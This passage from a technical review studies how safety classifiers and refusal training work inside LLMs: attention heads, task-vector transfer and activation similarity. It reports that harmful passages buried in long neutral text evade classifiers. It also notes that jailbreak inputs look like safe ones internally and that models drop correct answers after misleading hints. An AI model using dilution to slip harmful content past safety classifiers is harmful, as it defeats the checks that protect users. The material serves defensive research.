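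The choice of layer also affects how strong the evidence is. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examined a refusal-trained model that had become more compliant after fine-tuning on harmless data. Copying the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But only a normalisation step and the output layer follow that layer, so copying its activation is nearly the same as copying the original model's output. The result is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour changed in the final layer.

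### Why classifiers miss harmful passages in long texts

Chen and colleagues studied why classifiers fail on long inputs. They took short labelled texts from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each inside neutral Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The table shows the percentage of unsafe passages that some of the classifiers caught.

| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
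|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 78.1 | 69.1 | 36.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

Average recall of harmful texts across all the classifiers fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest, using the strict setting for those with a "controversial" label. Average recall of safe texts hardly changed. WildGuard's result at the longest length overstates how often it fails to recognize harm, because about 40% of its outputs at that length did not follow the required format and were counted as wrong.

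Length alone explains only part of the decline. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage, average recall fell from 85% to 68%. The larger problem is dilution, where neutral text draws attention away from the passage. In the six classifiers they examined internally, average attention to the passage from the answer position was 3.0 to 5.1 times lower at 32,768 words than at 256, and the verdict margin also fell. Attention and margin were still correlated (0.65) after the researchers controlled for length, as were margin and recall (0.83). These correlations are consistent with lost attention causing missed passages, but they don't establish it.

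### Six classifiers against their baselines

Chen and colleagues then ran the same unsafe texts through a baseline model for each of the six classifiers and recorded every head's attention to the harmful passage. They had decided in advance which results would count as strong, partial or no evidence that the heads were specific to the classifier. They used three measures:

- **Concentration:** the share of all attention to the passage that comes from the top 5% of heads.
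- **Ranking:** the Spearman correlation between the two models' rankings of heads by attention to the passage.
- **Dilution:** how much attention to the passage each head loses when the text doubles in length.

The next table shows concentration and ranking at 32,768 words. It also shows the average attention that each model's own top 5% of heads gave to the passage, and how much the two models' top heads overlap. PolyGuard is a multilingual classifier based on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and YuFeng-XGuard is based on Qwen3 8B.

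| Classifier | Top heads' share, baseline | Top heads' share, classifier | Attention on own top heads, relative to baseline | Rank correlation | Overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 20.0% | 33.7% | 5.28× | 0.746 | 0.130 |
| Nemotron v2 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 2.26× | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Nemotron v3 | 31.3% | 51.2% | 1.84× | 0.875 | 0.465 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 27.9% | 42.9% | 2.57× | 0.875 | 0.356 |
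| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 30.9% | 38.8% | 3.02× | 0.821 | 0.398 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 25.9% | 38.9% | 4.33× | 0.787 | 0.094 |

The top heads' share rose by 7.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The rankings stayed similar, with correlations from 0.746 to 0.960. Each classifier's top heads gave the passage 1.84 to 5.28 times as much attention as its baseline's top heads did. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies heads that already attend to harmful text rather than creating new pathways for finding it.

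The evidence from dilution is more mixed. If training multiplied every head's attention by the same factor, the loss per doubling of length would grow by that factor. The loss was 2.0 to 2.5 times as large as in the baseline for three classifiers and 1.3 to 1.5 times for two others. In Nemotron v3 it was 0.74 times as large, even though that model's top heads gave the passage more attention, so its training must have done something other than amplify all heads equally.

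At 256 words, a length closer to that of the texts classifiers are usually trained on, the top heads' share differed from the baseline's by only −0.3 to +8.4 points. Most of Llama Guard 3's gap at the longest length comes from a drop in the baseline's share. As the text grew, the top heads' share fell from 28.8% to 20.0% in the baseline, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while it stayed near 34% in Llama Guard 3.

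The wording around the text also affects this measure. The three Llama-based classifiers have the same baseline model, but at 256 words the share for that model's top heads was 28.8% in the comparison with Llama Guard 3 and 44.0% in the comparison with Nemotron v3. This difference is larger than any effect of fine-tuning at that length, and it probably comes from the classifiers' templates, since the harmful passages were the same.

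### Are the top heads the same ones?

A high correlation over all heads can hide a large turnover among the few that matter most. The Jaccard index in the last column measures this turnover as the number of heads in both top sets divided by the number in either. Chen and colleagues do not define the cut-off for these sets, but all six values match the top 5% of heads, rounded up. If that is the cut-off, Llama Guard 3 shares 12 of its top 52 heads with its baseline, and YuFeng-XGuard shares 10 of 58, compared with about three expected by chance in each case. The two Nemotron models share 33 of 52.

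To see how turnover can coexist with a high correlation, take the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose training leaves the top 12 alone but swaps the heads ranked 13 to 52 with those ranked 493 to 532. Eighty heads each move 480 places. With n heads and a change in rank d for each, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 80 × 480² / (1,024 × (1,024² − 1)) ≈ 0.90

That correlation is higher than the correlation for five of the six classifiers, even though forty ordinary heads have replaced most of the top group. Chen and colleagues would have counted a classifier's ranking as strongly different from its baseline's only if the correlation were below 0.7.

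This does not show that ordinary heads took over in Llama Guard 3. Training may instead have amplified heads that were already prominent, since a head that moved from 60th place to 50th would also enter the top 52. We can't tell which happened from the published figures, because they omit the baseline rank of each classifier's top heads. Comparing attention on top heads doesn't help either, because each model is measured on its own set. A direct test would be to select the parent's top heads and measure those same heads in the classifier. Training could well have strengthened some heads and recruited others, as Prakash and colleagues found with arithmetic training.

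Some of Llama Guard 3's turnover may reflect instruction tuning, because it was compared with the Instruct model, while Chen and colleagues list the pretrained model as its parent. This mismatch cannot explain the result for YuFeng-XGuard, which has the lowest overlap, because that model was compared with its listed parent.

It is also unclear whether these heads detect harm. The researchers measured attention only on unsafe passages, and a user's request in the middle of an encyclopedia article stands out whether or not it is harmful. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes heads in general-purpose models that find a relevant fact anywhere in a long text. Those heads' scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, and below 0.1 between different model families. Classification training might only strengthen this general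 retrieval ability. Chen and colleagues' test set included safe passages, so repeating the measurements on those passages would show whether the heads respond to harm or to anything out of place.

Finally, the researchers did not compare verdicts, because the baselines do not have "safe" and "unsafe" as set answers. Without the baselines' verdicts, nobody can tell whether their top heads influence their judgment of harm at all. The comparison seems easier to make than the researchers suggest. All the baselines they used can follow instructions, so they could answer the classifier's prompt, and the researchers could compare the logits of the two words in any case.

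### Increasing the attention of selected heads

Chen and colleagues tested whether the heads matter inside the classifiers. For each head, they divided the attention per token on the harmful passage by the attention per token on the surrounding text. They selected the 5% of heads that ranked highest on this ratio across all text lengths. They then multiplied these heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8 on texts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, and rescaled the attention weights to sum to 1.

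Average recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points from a baseline of 47.8%. The same operation on an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The selected heads therefore influence the verdict, and more attention to the passage makes the classifiers more likely to detect it.

The control is less demanding than it looks, because multiplication has little effect on a head that was ignoring the passage. If a head gives the passage a share s of its attention, multiplying by α changes the share to

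αs / (1 + (α − 1)s)

With α = 8, an attention share of 9% becomes 44%, but a share of 0.2% becomes 1.6%. The random heads may have failed to help only because their shares rose much less. Giving both groups the same final share would make the comparison fairer.

When the researchers hid the neutral text and left only the passage and the template visible, the classifiers' recall rose by 22.5 points to 70.2%. Hiding everything except an equal amount of neutral text lowered it to 24.0%. Increasing the attention of the selected heads produced less than a third of the 22.5-point gain, so other heads or the MLP layers probably contribute too.

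A version that does not require the passage's location had a larger effect. It divides selected heads' attention scores by a number below 1 before converting them into weights, so each head focuses more on the text it already attended to most. With settings chosen for each classifier and text length, the average F1 rose from 64.9 to 76.4 on the held-out part of the benchmark. The false-positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 21.9%, which suggests that the heads attend strongly to some harmless text too.

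All these interventions were on the classifiers, so they support a causal role for the heads after training but don't show whether the same heads had that role in the parent. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, also intervened on heads inside classifiers, but theirs write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They identified one set of heads that affects the reasoning and another that affects the decision, then used both sets to train the model to base its verdict on its reasoning. Tracing the heads in the same way in a parent could show whether classification training creates these separate sets or the classifier inherits them.

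### An inherited route in a security model

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026), a Cisco study, compares causal effects in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as they judge whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, are malicious. Neither model had content-safety classification training. According to Cisco, Foundation-Sec's training covered cybersecurity in general, not the classification of scripts. Its developers continued pretraining the base Llama 3.1 8B on security texts, then tuned it to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tuned separately from the same base model, so differences between the two include the effects of two separate courses of instruction tuning.

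Fetterman matched malicious scripts with harmless ones that contained the same suspicious commands, so a model could not succeed just by spotting those commands. The main analysis used 293 pairs in which the model had judged both scripts correctly. Patching four attention heads in layer 12 reduced Foundation-Sec's average margin in favour of "malicious" from about 4.71 to 0.89, a fall of 81%. The patching changed the verdict in 87 pairs.

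Fetterman describes patching as a test of whether activations from a malicious script can make a harmless one look malicious. But the reported effects are reductions in the malicious margin, which is what putting activations from a harmless script into a malicious one would produce. These reductions are better evidence that Foundation-Sec relies on these heads than that the heads are enough by themselves. Turning heads off reduced the margin less, by an average of 2.17 for the five strongest.

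The route in Llama was similar. The same head in the first layer responded to suspicious parts of the script in 14 of 18 pairs, and layer 12 again had the strongest effect on the verdict. But Llama's main heads in that layer were 28, 4 and 3, whereas Foundation-Sec relied most on head 15, with heads 5, 4 and 28 also important. Fetterman concludes that security training concentrated an inherited circuit rather than building a new detector. Much as in *LongGuard*, the evidence for inheritance is good for layers but weaker for individual heads.

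Foundation-Sec correctly judged all 148 scripts in 74 matched pairs. Llama judged 95.3% correctly, and its seven errors were all harmless scripts that it wrongly flagged. Foundation-Sec was less confident about malicious scripts, with an average margin of 3.75 compared with Llama's 8.15. A general shift of the margin towards "harmless" could explain both results without any improvement in detection. Qwen3Guard's boundary shifted in a similar way when its training set contained more safe examples.

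Foundation-Sec was also more brittle. It missed some malicious scripts after changes to their surface form that didn't affect what they did, while Llama caught all of them. A smaller margin would make such errors more likely, but Fetterman found a more specific cause for some of them. The heads in layer 12 still carried evidence that the script was malicious, but MLP computation around the boundary with layer 13 reversed the effect of that evidence on the verdict. Fetterman attributes this to training, which had taught the model to associate the usual forms of commands with maliciousness.

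A comparison limited to attention heads would have found an intact route and missed this change. *LongGuard* did not examine MLP layers, so it may have missed a similar change. Comparing heads one at a time can also miss changes in the connections between them. Wang and colleagues found that such changes made up the larger part of the change in their mathematical models.

### Exchanging parts between training stages

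Exchanging attention patterns between a classifier and its parent would be a stronger test of whether their attention heads do the same work. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a similar test for a different behaviour, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint undid 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting random sets of eight undid at most 8%.

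To test whether alignment training had built this behaviour into the heads, the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for the main heads into the aligned model. The aligned model's tendency to follow hints barely changed. They then studied two models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made hints more influential. They ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, keeping its own weights for everything else. This moved the influence of hints in which the user suggests an answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

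In one of the models, some of the random sets of layers used as controls had as large an effect as the chosen six layers, apparently because they included a layer with an important head. New random sets that excluded such layers all had less than half the effect of the chosen six.

The same exchange would test *LongGuard*'s conclusion directly. A researcher could run Llama Guard 3 with the attention patterns of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and measure how many harmful passages it still caught. The pretrained model would not need to classify the passages itself. If recall fell sharply, detection would depend largely on the changes in attention patterns. If it hardly fell, the important changes would be in what the heads pass on or in the MLP layers.

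Asking a pretrained parent model for verdicts in Llama Guard's template could give misleading results. Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models could barely answer questions in a chat template. In that format, alignment seemed to make four models more likely to follow hints, but in plain text the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

Other comparisons of heads before and after training give mixed evidence on whether the same heads are used. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that heads representing the task a prompt sets already exist in pretrained models, largely in the same places and with similar causal effects. Instruction-tuned models have more of them for most tasks. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) emphasises heads that belong to a reasoning model's circuit but not to its baseline's, and tests their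 importance by switching them off. These heads may be new to the task, or they may already have contributed to it but fallen below the threshold for inclusion in the baseline's circuit.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied a judgment closer in form to classification, which was whether a statement, sometimes containing a negation, is true. Linear probes could read the truth almost perfectly from all six base models and their post-trained versions, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until post-training corrected the problem. Laubrock swapped activations between the base and post-trained versions in four model families and found that, from the middle layers onwards, the correction was in the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement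 itself also contributed, strongly in one family. Most of the change was therefore in how the models used information they already had, but it began well before the last layer.

In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 labelled examples to a model's fine-tuning data, each asking whether a person or an AI had written a news text. This is similar to training a classifier. The model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgments of chat messages became worse than chance. Probes on the texts themselves changed little. On the chat messages, the model's answers followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on the base model's activations for news texts. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to use a distinction that was already in the base model, and applied it to chat messages, where it no longer held.

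## Can the change be separated out in the weights and moved to another model?

Swapping activations between a parent and its classifier tests one layer and one text at a time. Subtracting their weights isolates the whole change at once, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and only alters them. With P for the parent's weights and G for the classifier's, researchers call the difference the task vector:

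τ = G − P

Adding τ to the parent model P gives back the classifier exactly. Adding it to a different model tests whether the change depends on details of P.

### Adding, scaling and negating a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term. Their edits all have the form

θ_new = θ + λτ

where θ stands for the weights of the model being edited. A λ between 0 and 1 applies part of the change, a λ above 1 exaggerates it, and a negative λ reverses it.

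Their experiment closest to safety used negation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled version of the task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. The model still predicted Wikipedia text almost as well, with perplexity rising only from 16.4 to 16.9 (lower is better). Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the effect came from the task vector's direction.

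Ilharco and colleagues tested adding task vectors together in image classifiers. Models with the vectors for two tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and the best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which the researchers suggest limits interference.

For a single weight matrix W, addition is exact. If two courses of fine-tuning change W by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, then for any input vector h

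(W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)h = Wh + ΔW₁h + ΔW₂h

For a whole network, the sum is only an approximation, because the network is nonlinear and changes to earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones. The approximation tends to be better when the changes are small.

### Why the models need a common starting point

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, derive what a task vector contains. Under plain gradient descent, each training step t changes W in proportion to the layer's input xₜ and the gradient gₜ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With ηₜ for the learning rate, the total change and its effect on a new input h are

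ΔW = −Σₜ ηₜ gₜ xₜᵀ

ΔW h = −Σₜ ηₜ (xₜ · h) gₜ

The weight change affects a layer's output to the extent that the layer's input resembles the inputs from training, and it moves the output in directions that reduced the training loss. For the change to work when added to another model, these input and output directions must represent the same things in that model.

In case A of the earlier toy model, training changes the readout from (1, 1) to (3, 1), so the task vector is (2, 0). Suppose another model has the same two features in the opposite order, with requests first and harmful topics second. Adding (2, 0) to its readout increases the weight on the request feature instead of the harmful-topic feature. The margin for "How do I wash a car?" rises from −0.5 to 1.5, which is a false alarm, and the statement about stealing still passes as safe.

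Son and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. When they added one model's task vectors to the other, average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 62.2% to 54.2%. The two models arranged images in much the same way, but along different directions. Rotating the task vectors to match the second model's directions, using a small set of example images, raised accuracy to about 80%. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) reports a similar improvement from rotation. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues also attribute failed transfers to mismatched parameter spaces in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025).

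Merging can fail even when models share a starting point. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight models they had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 3B on different language tasks. Averaging the weights lowered accuracy only from 95.4% to 93.7% on a sentiment task, but from 73.2% to 38.0% on WNLI, a test of pronoun references. Four other merging methods also did badly on WNLI, although the WNLI scores appear to be based on only 71 test items.

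When Cao and colleagues merged the models in pairs, four measures of conflict between the task vectors did not significantly predict the losses. The distance between the two models' last-layer activations on the same inputs did significantly predict them for four of the five merging methods. Cao and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters far more than the merging method. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites other work in which both the tasks and the method mattered.

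### Guard Vector: moving Llama Guard 3 into Korean

In *Guard Vector*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at the Korean telecoms company KT used task arithmetic to build a Korean safety classifier without labelling Korean training data. They subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B from those of Llama Guard 3 8B and added the difference, unscaled (λ = 1), to a Korean model with the same architecture. They did no further training.

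The transfer leaves out changes to the embeddings (the tokens' initial vectors), the output layer and the scaling weights of the normalisation steps, so the combined model keeps the Korean model's own values for these.

Lee and colleagues describe the receiving model as one with continued pretraining on Korean text. In the main experiment, it was NCSoft's Llama-VARCO-8B-Instruct, which had also received supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The test was to label chatbot replies in Korean as safe or unsafe.

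| Classifier | Receiving model | Test set | F1, original classifier | F1, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama-VARCO (Korean) | KT's own harmlessness set | 82.05 | 91.62 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama-VARCO (Korean) | Kor Ethical QA | 83.29 | 94.80 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3.1-Korean-8B-Instruct | Kor Ethical QA | 83.29 | 87.38 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat | ChineseSafe | 43.52 | 48.14 |
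| Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B-Instruct (Japanese) | LLM-jp Toxicity | 73.40 | 80.66 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | ko-gemma-2-9b-it (Korean) | KT's own harmlessness set | 63.79 | 74.39 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | ko-gemma-2-9b-it (Korean) | Korean translation of WildGuardMix | 35.07 | 45.36 |

ShieldGemma is Google's safety classifier, built on Gemma 2. The combined model beat the original classifier in every comparison. On Kor Ethical QA, the gain was 11.5 points with one Korean model and 4.1 with another. The Chinese result is poor in absolute terms, because flagging every example in that balanced dataset would score 67.

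### What the gain measures

The comparison with Llama Guard 3 does not measure what the Guard Vector contributes. Write K for the weights of the Korean model. For all the weights that Lee and colleagues transferred, the combined model is

K + (G − P) = G + (K − P)

Adding the Guard Vector to the Korean model is the same as adding the Korean training to Llama Guard 3. The rise from 82.05 to 91.62 therefore comes from the Korean training and the Korean model's embeddings, output layer and normalisation weights. The researchers don't report testing the Korean model without the Guard Vector, which would be needed to measure the vector's effect.

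An instruction-tuned model can do some safety classification without being fine-tuned for it. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama Guard 3 as classifiers on English data. The Instruct model had a higher F1 on the safety dataset BeaverTails (73.2 against 66.5) but a much lower one on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (53.0 against 80.8).

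Better detection may not explain the gain over Llama Guard 3 either. Nearly all of the gain came from recall, which rose from 69.6% to 84.9% on KT's own set and from 71.4% to 90.4% on Kor Ethical QA. The share of safe replies wrongly flagged also rose, from 0.08% to 0.41% on the first set and from 0.03% to 0.37% on the second. Llama Guard 3 had a high threshold for flagging Korean text, so raising every verdict margin by the same amount would have caught many more unsafe replies and added a few false alarms.

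A rough calculation shows that such a shift could account for the whole gain. It assumes that the margins of safe and unsafe replies follow normal distributions with the same spread. On Kor Ethical QA, Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate places the threshold 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for safe replies, and its recall places it 0.6 below the mean for unsafe ones, so the two means are 4.0 standard deviations apart. For the combined model, the distances are 2.7 and 1.3, which also total 4.0. On KT's own set, the total is 3.7 for both models. These estimates depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, where Llama Guard 3 made only a handful of false alarms, but they give no sign that the combined model separates safe from unsafe replies any better than Llama Guard 3 does.

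The combined model also made more errors than Llama Guard 3 on 108 harmless replies chosen because their wording might trigger a false alarm. It got five wrong (95.4% accuracy), compared with one for Llama Guard 3 (99.1%).

Better evidence that the Korean training improved detection comes from a later stage, when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same labelled Korean replies. On KT's own set, Llama Guard 3 then missed 6.4% of unsafe replies and the combined model missed 2.4%, with nearly equal false-alarm rates (0.74% and 0.82%). On Kor Ethical QA, the combined model again had both higher recall and more false alarms (0.46% against 0.06%).

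Several simple controls would separate these explanations.

| Control | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The Korean model alone, given Llama Guard's template | How much the Guard Vector contributes |
| The Korean model plus a random vector of the same size in each layer | Whether the vector's direction matters |
| Llama Guard 3 with its threshold moved to match the combined model's false-alarm rate | Whether detection improved or the margins only shifted |
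| The combined model on English text | Whether the gain depends on better Korean |
| Values of λ from 0 to 2 | Whether λ = 1 is too weak or too strong for the new model |
| Probes for policy categories in the Korean model, before and after the addition | Whether the vector brought new features with it |

### Does a successful transplant favour reweighting?

If the Korean model cannot classify well without the Guard Vector, the transplant supports the reweighting view. The vector responds to features of the original Llama 3.1, and it still works after Korean training has altered the model. Those features must therefore have survived the training with roughly the same directions.

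The combined model computes its verdict margin with the Korean model's own output-layer weight vectors for the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens. The classifier can therefore apparently work without any changes that classification training made to Llama Guard 3's output layer. The blocks only have to move the final vector along a direction that an ordinary language model already uses to choose between the two words.

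However, a task vector can carry a new feature as easily as a strengthened existing one. In case C, the task vector contains the incoming and outgoing weights of the MLP unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Adding it to any model that has x₁ and x₂ in the same places creates the third coordinate there too. The unit could also write its result along the existing direction for "unsafe", in which case the output layer would not need to change.

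The transplant is therefore evidence that the change uses inherited features as inputs and produces its result through an inherited readout, but it does not show what happens in between. The last control in the table would help, because a probe that could find a policy category only after the addition would suggest a new feature.

### Merging one safety classifier with another

Two research groups have merged safety classifiers with other safety classifiers. Both used small models that produce label scores instead of text, so the results may not apply to classifiers such as Llama Guard.

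O'Neill and colleagues at DynamoAI merged classifiers for single policies with a classifier trained on many policies. The average F1 rose from 90.48 to 90.76 on seven public datasets and from 88.54 to 89.52 on four of their own. These gains are small for a procedure that tried up to 50 combinations and kept the one that scored best on validation data. On average, the best merges combined only the attention weights, or everything except the classification layer. They took the embeddings and classification layer from the best single model. As with Guard Vector, the useful changes could be combined without combining the output layers.

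In *HM3*, Hackmann (2024) merged pairs of classifiers based on BERT, an older Google language model, keeping each classifier's own labels in a shared output layer. Hackmann tried 500 merges in a search. Each merge discarded a random part of both task vectors and divided the remaining entries by the fraction kept, so that the expected change stayed the same.

The best merge of a jailbreak detector and a hate-speech detector had an average F1 of 0.829, compared with 0.768 for the separate models. The best merge of a phishing detector and a sentiment classifier scored 0.925, slightly below the separate models' 0.939, while plain averaging scored 0.832.

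The best merges in the first pair kept a small fraction of the task-vector entries, so many of the weight changes seem to have been unnecessary. Hackmann also found that removing entries from the hate-speech detector's task vector improved the detector without any merging, but stronger classifiers did not benefit. Part of the first pair's gain may therefore come from undoing overfitting in a weak classifier.

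Neither group subtracted a safety classifier's task vector, and a search found no other experiment that did. Subtracting Llama Guard 3's vector from an instruction-tuned Llama could show whether the model needs the same weights to recognise harm when it is not acting as a classifier. The experiment would need control tasks, since subtracting a task vector (negation) can also affect unrelated behaviour. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), an audit of negation in robot-control models, selects the smallest scale that reduces the target skill's success rate to zero, then favours settings that preserve the other skills. As the title indicates, suppressing the skill was easier than leaving the other skills unaffected.

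Subtracting a task vector can also change which inputs activate a unit, not just reverse the unit's output. If case C's MLP unit had zero weights in the parent, subtraction would reverse the signs of both its incoming and outgoing weights. The unit would then compute max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and write the negative of the result. It would respond to the harmless statement about washing a car, which did not activate it in the classifier.

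### How many directions does the change use?

Besides discarding individual entries, one can simplify a weight change by limiting its rank, which is the number of independent input directions it responds to and also the number of independent output directions it can produce. LoRA limits rank by design. NVIDIA used a rank of 8 for Nemotron Safety Guard v3, so the change to each query or value matrix responds to at most 8 independent directions in its 4,096-dimensional input. With two such matrices in each of 32 blocks, the total is at most 512 directions.

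Full fine-tuning sets no such limit on rank. Each term gₜxₜᵀ in the sum above has rank one, but thousands of training tokens contribute terms, so the sum can reach full rank. In practice, a few directions may still account for most of the change.

The rank of the change, even a low one, does not show whether fine-tuning reweighted existing features or added new ones. The change ΔW = 0.1W makes every output of a matrix 10% stronger and adds nothing new, yet it has the same rank as W. Adding the new unit in case C takes only a rank-one change to the MLP's input matrix and another to its output matrix. NVIDIA's eight directions per matrix could therefore include new features.

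It is more useful to ask which inputs activate the change and whether the old weights could have produced the same outputs. Researchers have measured both for refusal training.

### The weight change in refusal training

Jain and colleagues' 2024 study of refusal training worked mainly with small transformers and an artificial language. Each input contained operations and a string of symbols to apply them to, and whether an operation was unsafe depended on the string. The models first learned to carry out all the operations. Refusal training then taught them to output a single "null" token for unsafe inputs and keep answering safe ones.

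The researchers compared three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and unlearning (which also penalises the unwanted answer). For the first MLP matrix in each of the last two blocks, they calculated ΔW, the weights after refusal training minus the weights before.

The change acted mainly on unsafe inputs. This fits reweighting, since ΔW can treat unsafe inputs differently only if the activations that reach it already differ from those for safe inputs. However, the outputs of ΔW lay mostly in directions that the old matrix W could not produce, which fits addition. The two results resemble case C. But the earlier layers also changed during training, so the difference that ΔW responds to may be partly new.

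The result about output directions should be compared with ordinary instruction tuning, because even a random direction would lie largely outside W's range. In an MLP that expands its input fourfold, as in Llama 3.2 1B, W can reach only a quarter of the output dimensions, so a random direction would have a component of about 0.87 of its length (√0.75) outside that range. Jain and colleagues found that refusal training's changes lay much further outside W's range than instruction tuning's did. The output directions are also combinations of hidden units inside the MLP, and they become features in the residual stream only after the nonlinear function and the second MLP matrix.

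The researchers measured the effect on activations by taking each input's distance from the average unsafe activation and subtracting its distance from the average safe one. This score was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, and the gap was widest in the deeper layers. After training, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks, which are unsafe inputs altered to avoid refusal, had activations like those of safe inputs, and ΔW hardly affected them.

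Jain and colleagues also scaled the change, using W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 gradually separated the two groups. With α above 1, models trained with supervised fine-tuning resisted jailbreaks better and did as well as before on safe inputs. This is better evidence of cause than the geometry, because the researchers altered the change and observed the effect on behaviour.

They found similar groups of activations in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. They compared pretrained models with chat versions, so the differences reflect instruction tuning as well as refusal training. The synthetic experiments isolate refusal training, but in much smaller models.

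Classification training may not produce the same pattern. A refusal-trained model still has to give many different answers to safe inputs, so training favors weight changes that have little effect on those inputs. A classifier has to answer "safe" to every safe input, including requests that the original model would have answered at length, so its weight change probably has to act on both safe and unsafe text. The weights of Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 are public, so a researcher could check this without training by measuring the length of ΔW h relative to that of h in every layer, for safe and unsafe conversations.

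## How far do the activations move, and do the measures mean anything?

A change in the weights matters only through its effect on the activations passed to later layers. Researchers often summarise that effect with cosine similarity or centred kernel alignment (CKA), both of which equal 1 when the activations are unchanged. Anyone with the weights of a classifier and its parent can compute these scores in minutes, but interpreting them is harder because neither can be used to distinguish between the three views.

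### What the two scores ignore

Cosine similarity compares a token's activation vector h in the parent with its vector h′ at the same layer of the fine-tuned model:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Cosine similarity compares activation vectors before and after fine-tuning, and researchers usually average it over many tokens. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, so it stays at 1 if fine-tuning makes a vector longer without turning it. A value near 1 can also correspond to a sizeable change. If the cosine is c, the distance between the old and new vectors is at least √(1 − c²) times the old vector's length. That is 9% of the length for a cosine of 0.996, and 28% for 0.96.

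CKA compares how two models arrange a whole set of texts. Let X hold the parent's activations, with one row per text, and let Y hold the fine-tuned model's. After subtracting each column's average, the usual linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a simpler way to picture it. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of texts. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables.

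CKA stays the same if you shift all the activations by the same vector, rotate them together, or multiply them by the same number. Ignoring rotation helps when the two models were trained separately and use different directions for the same features. It helps less when comparing a classifier with its parent. If training swapped the toy model's two coordinates, CKA would still be 1, but the parent's readout would now treat requests as harmful topics. Cosine similarity would detect the swap.

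### The four toy changes

For the four toy prompts, the parent's two centred columns are uncorrelated and each has a sum of squares of 1, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √2. In case B, where training triples the harm coordinate, YᵀX has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 9 and 1. The score is therefore

CKA = (3² + 1²) / (√2 × √(9² + 1²)) = 10 / √164 ≈ 0.78

The table gives both scores for all four cases. The cosine column is an average over the prompts whose vectors are nonzero in both models, since the angle is undefined if either vector is zero.

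| Case | CKA | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A: only the readout changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: the harm coordinate triples | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| C: a new coordinate appears | 0.94 | 0.94 |
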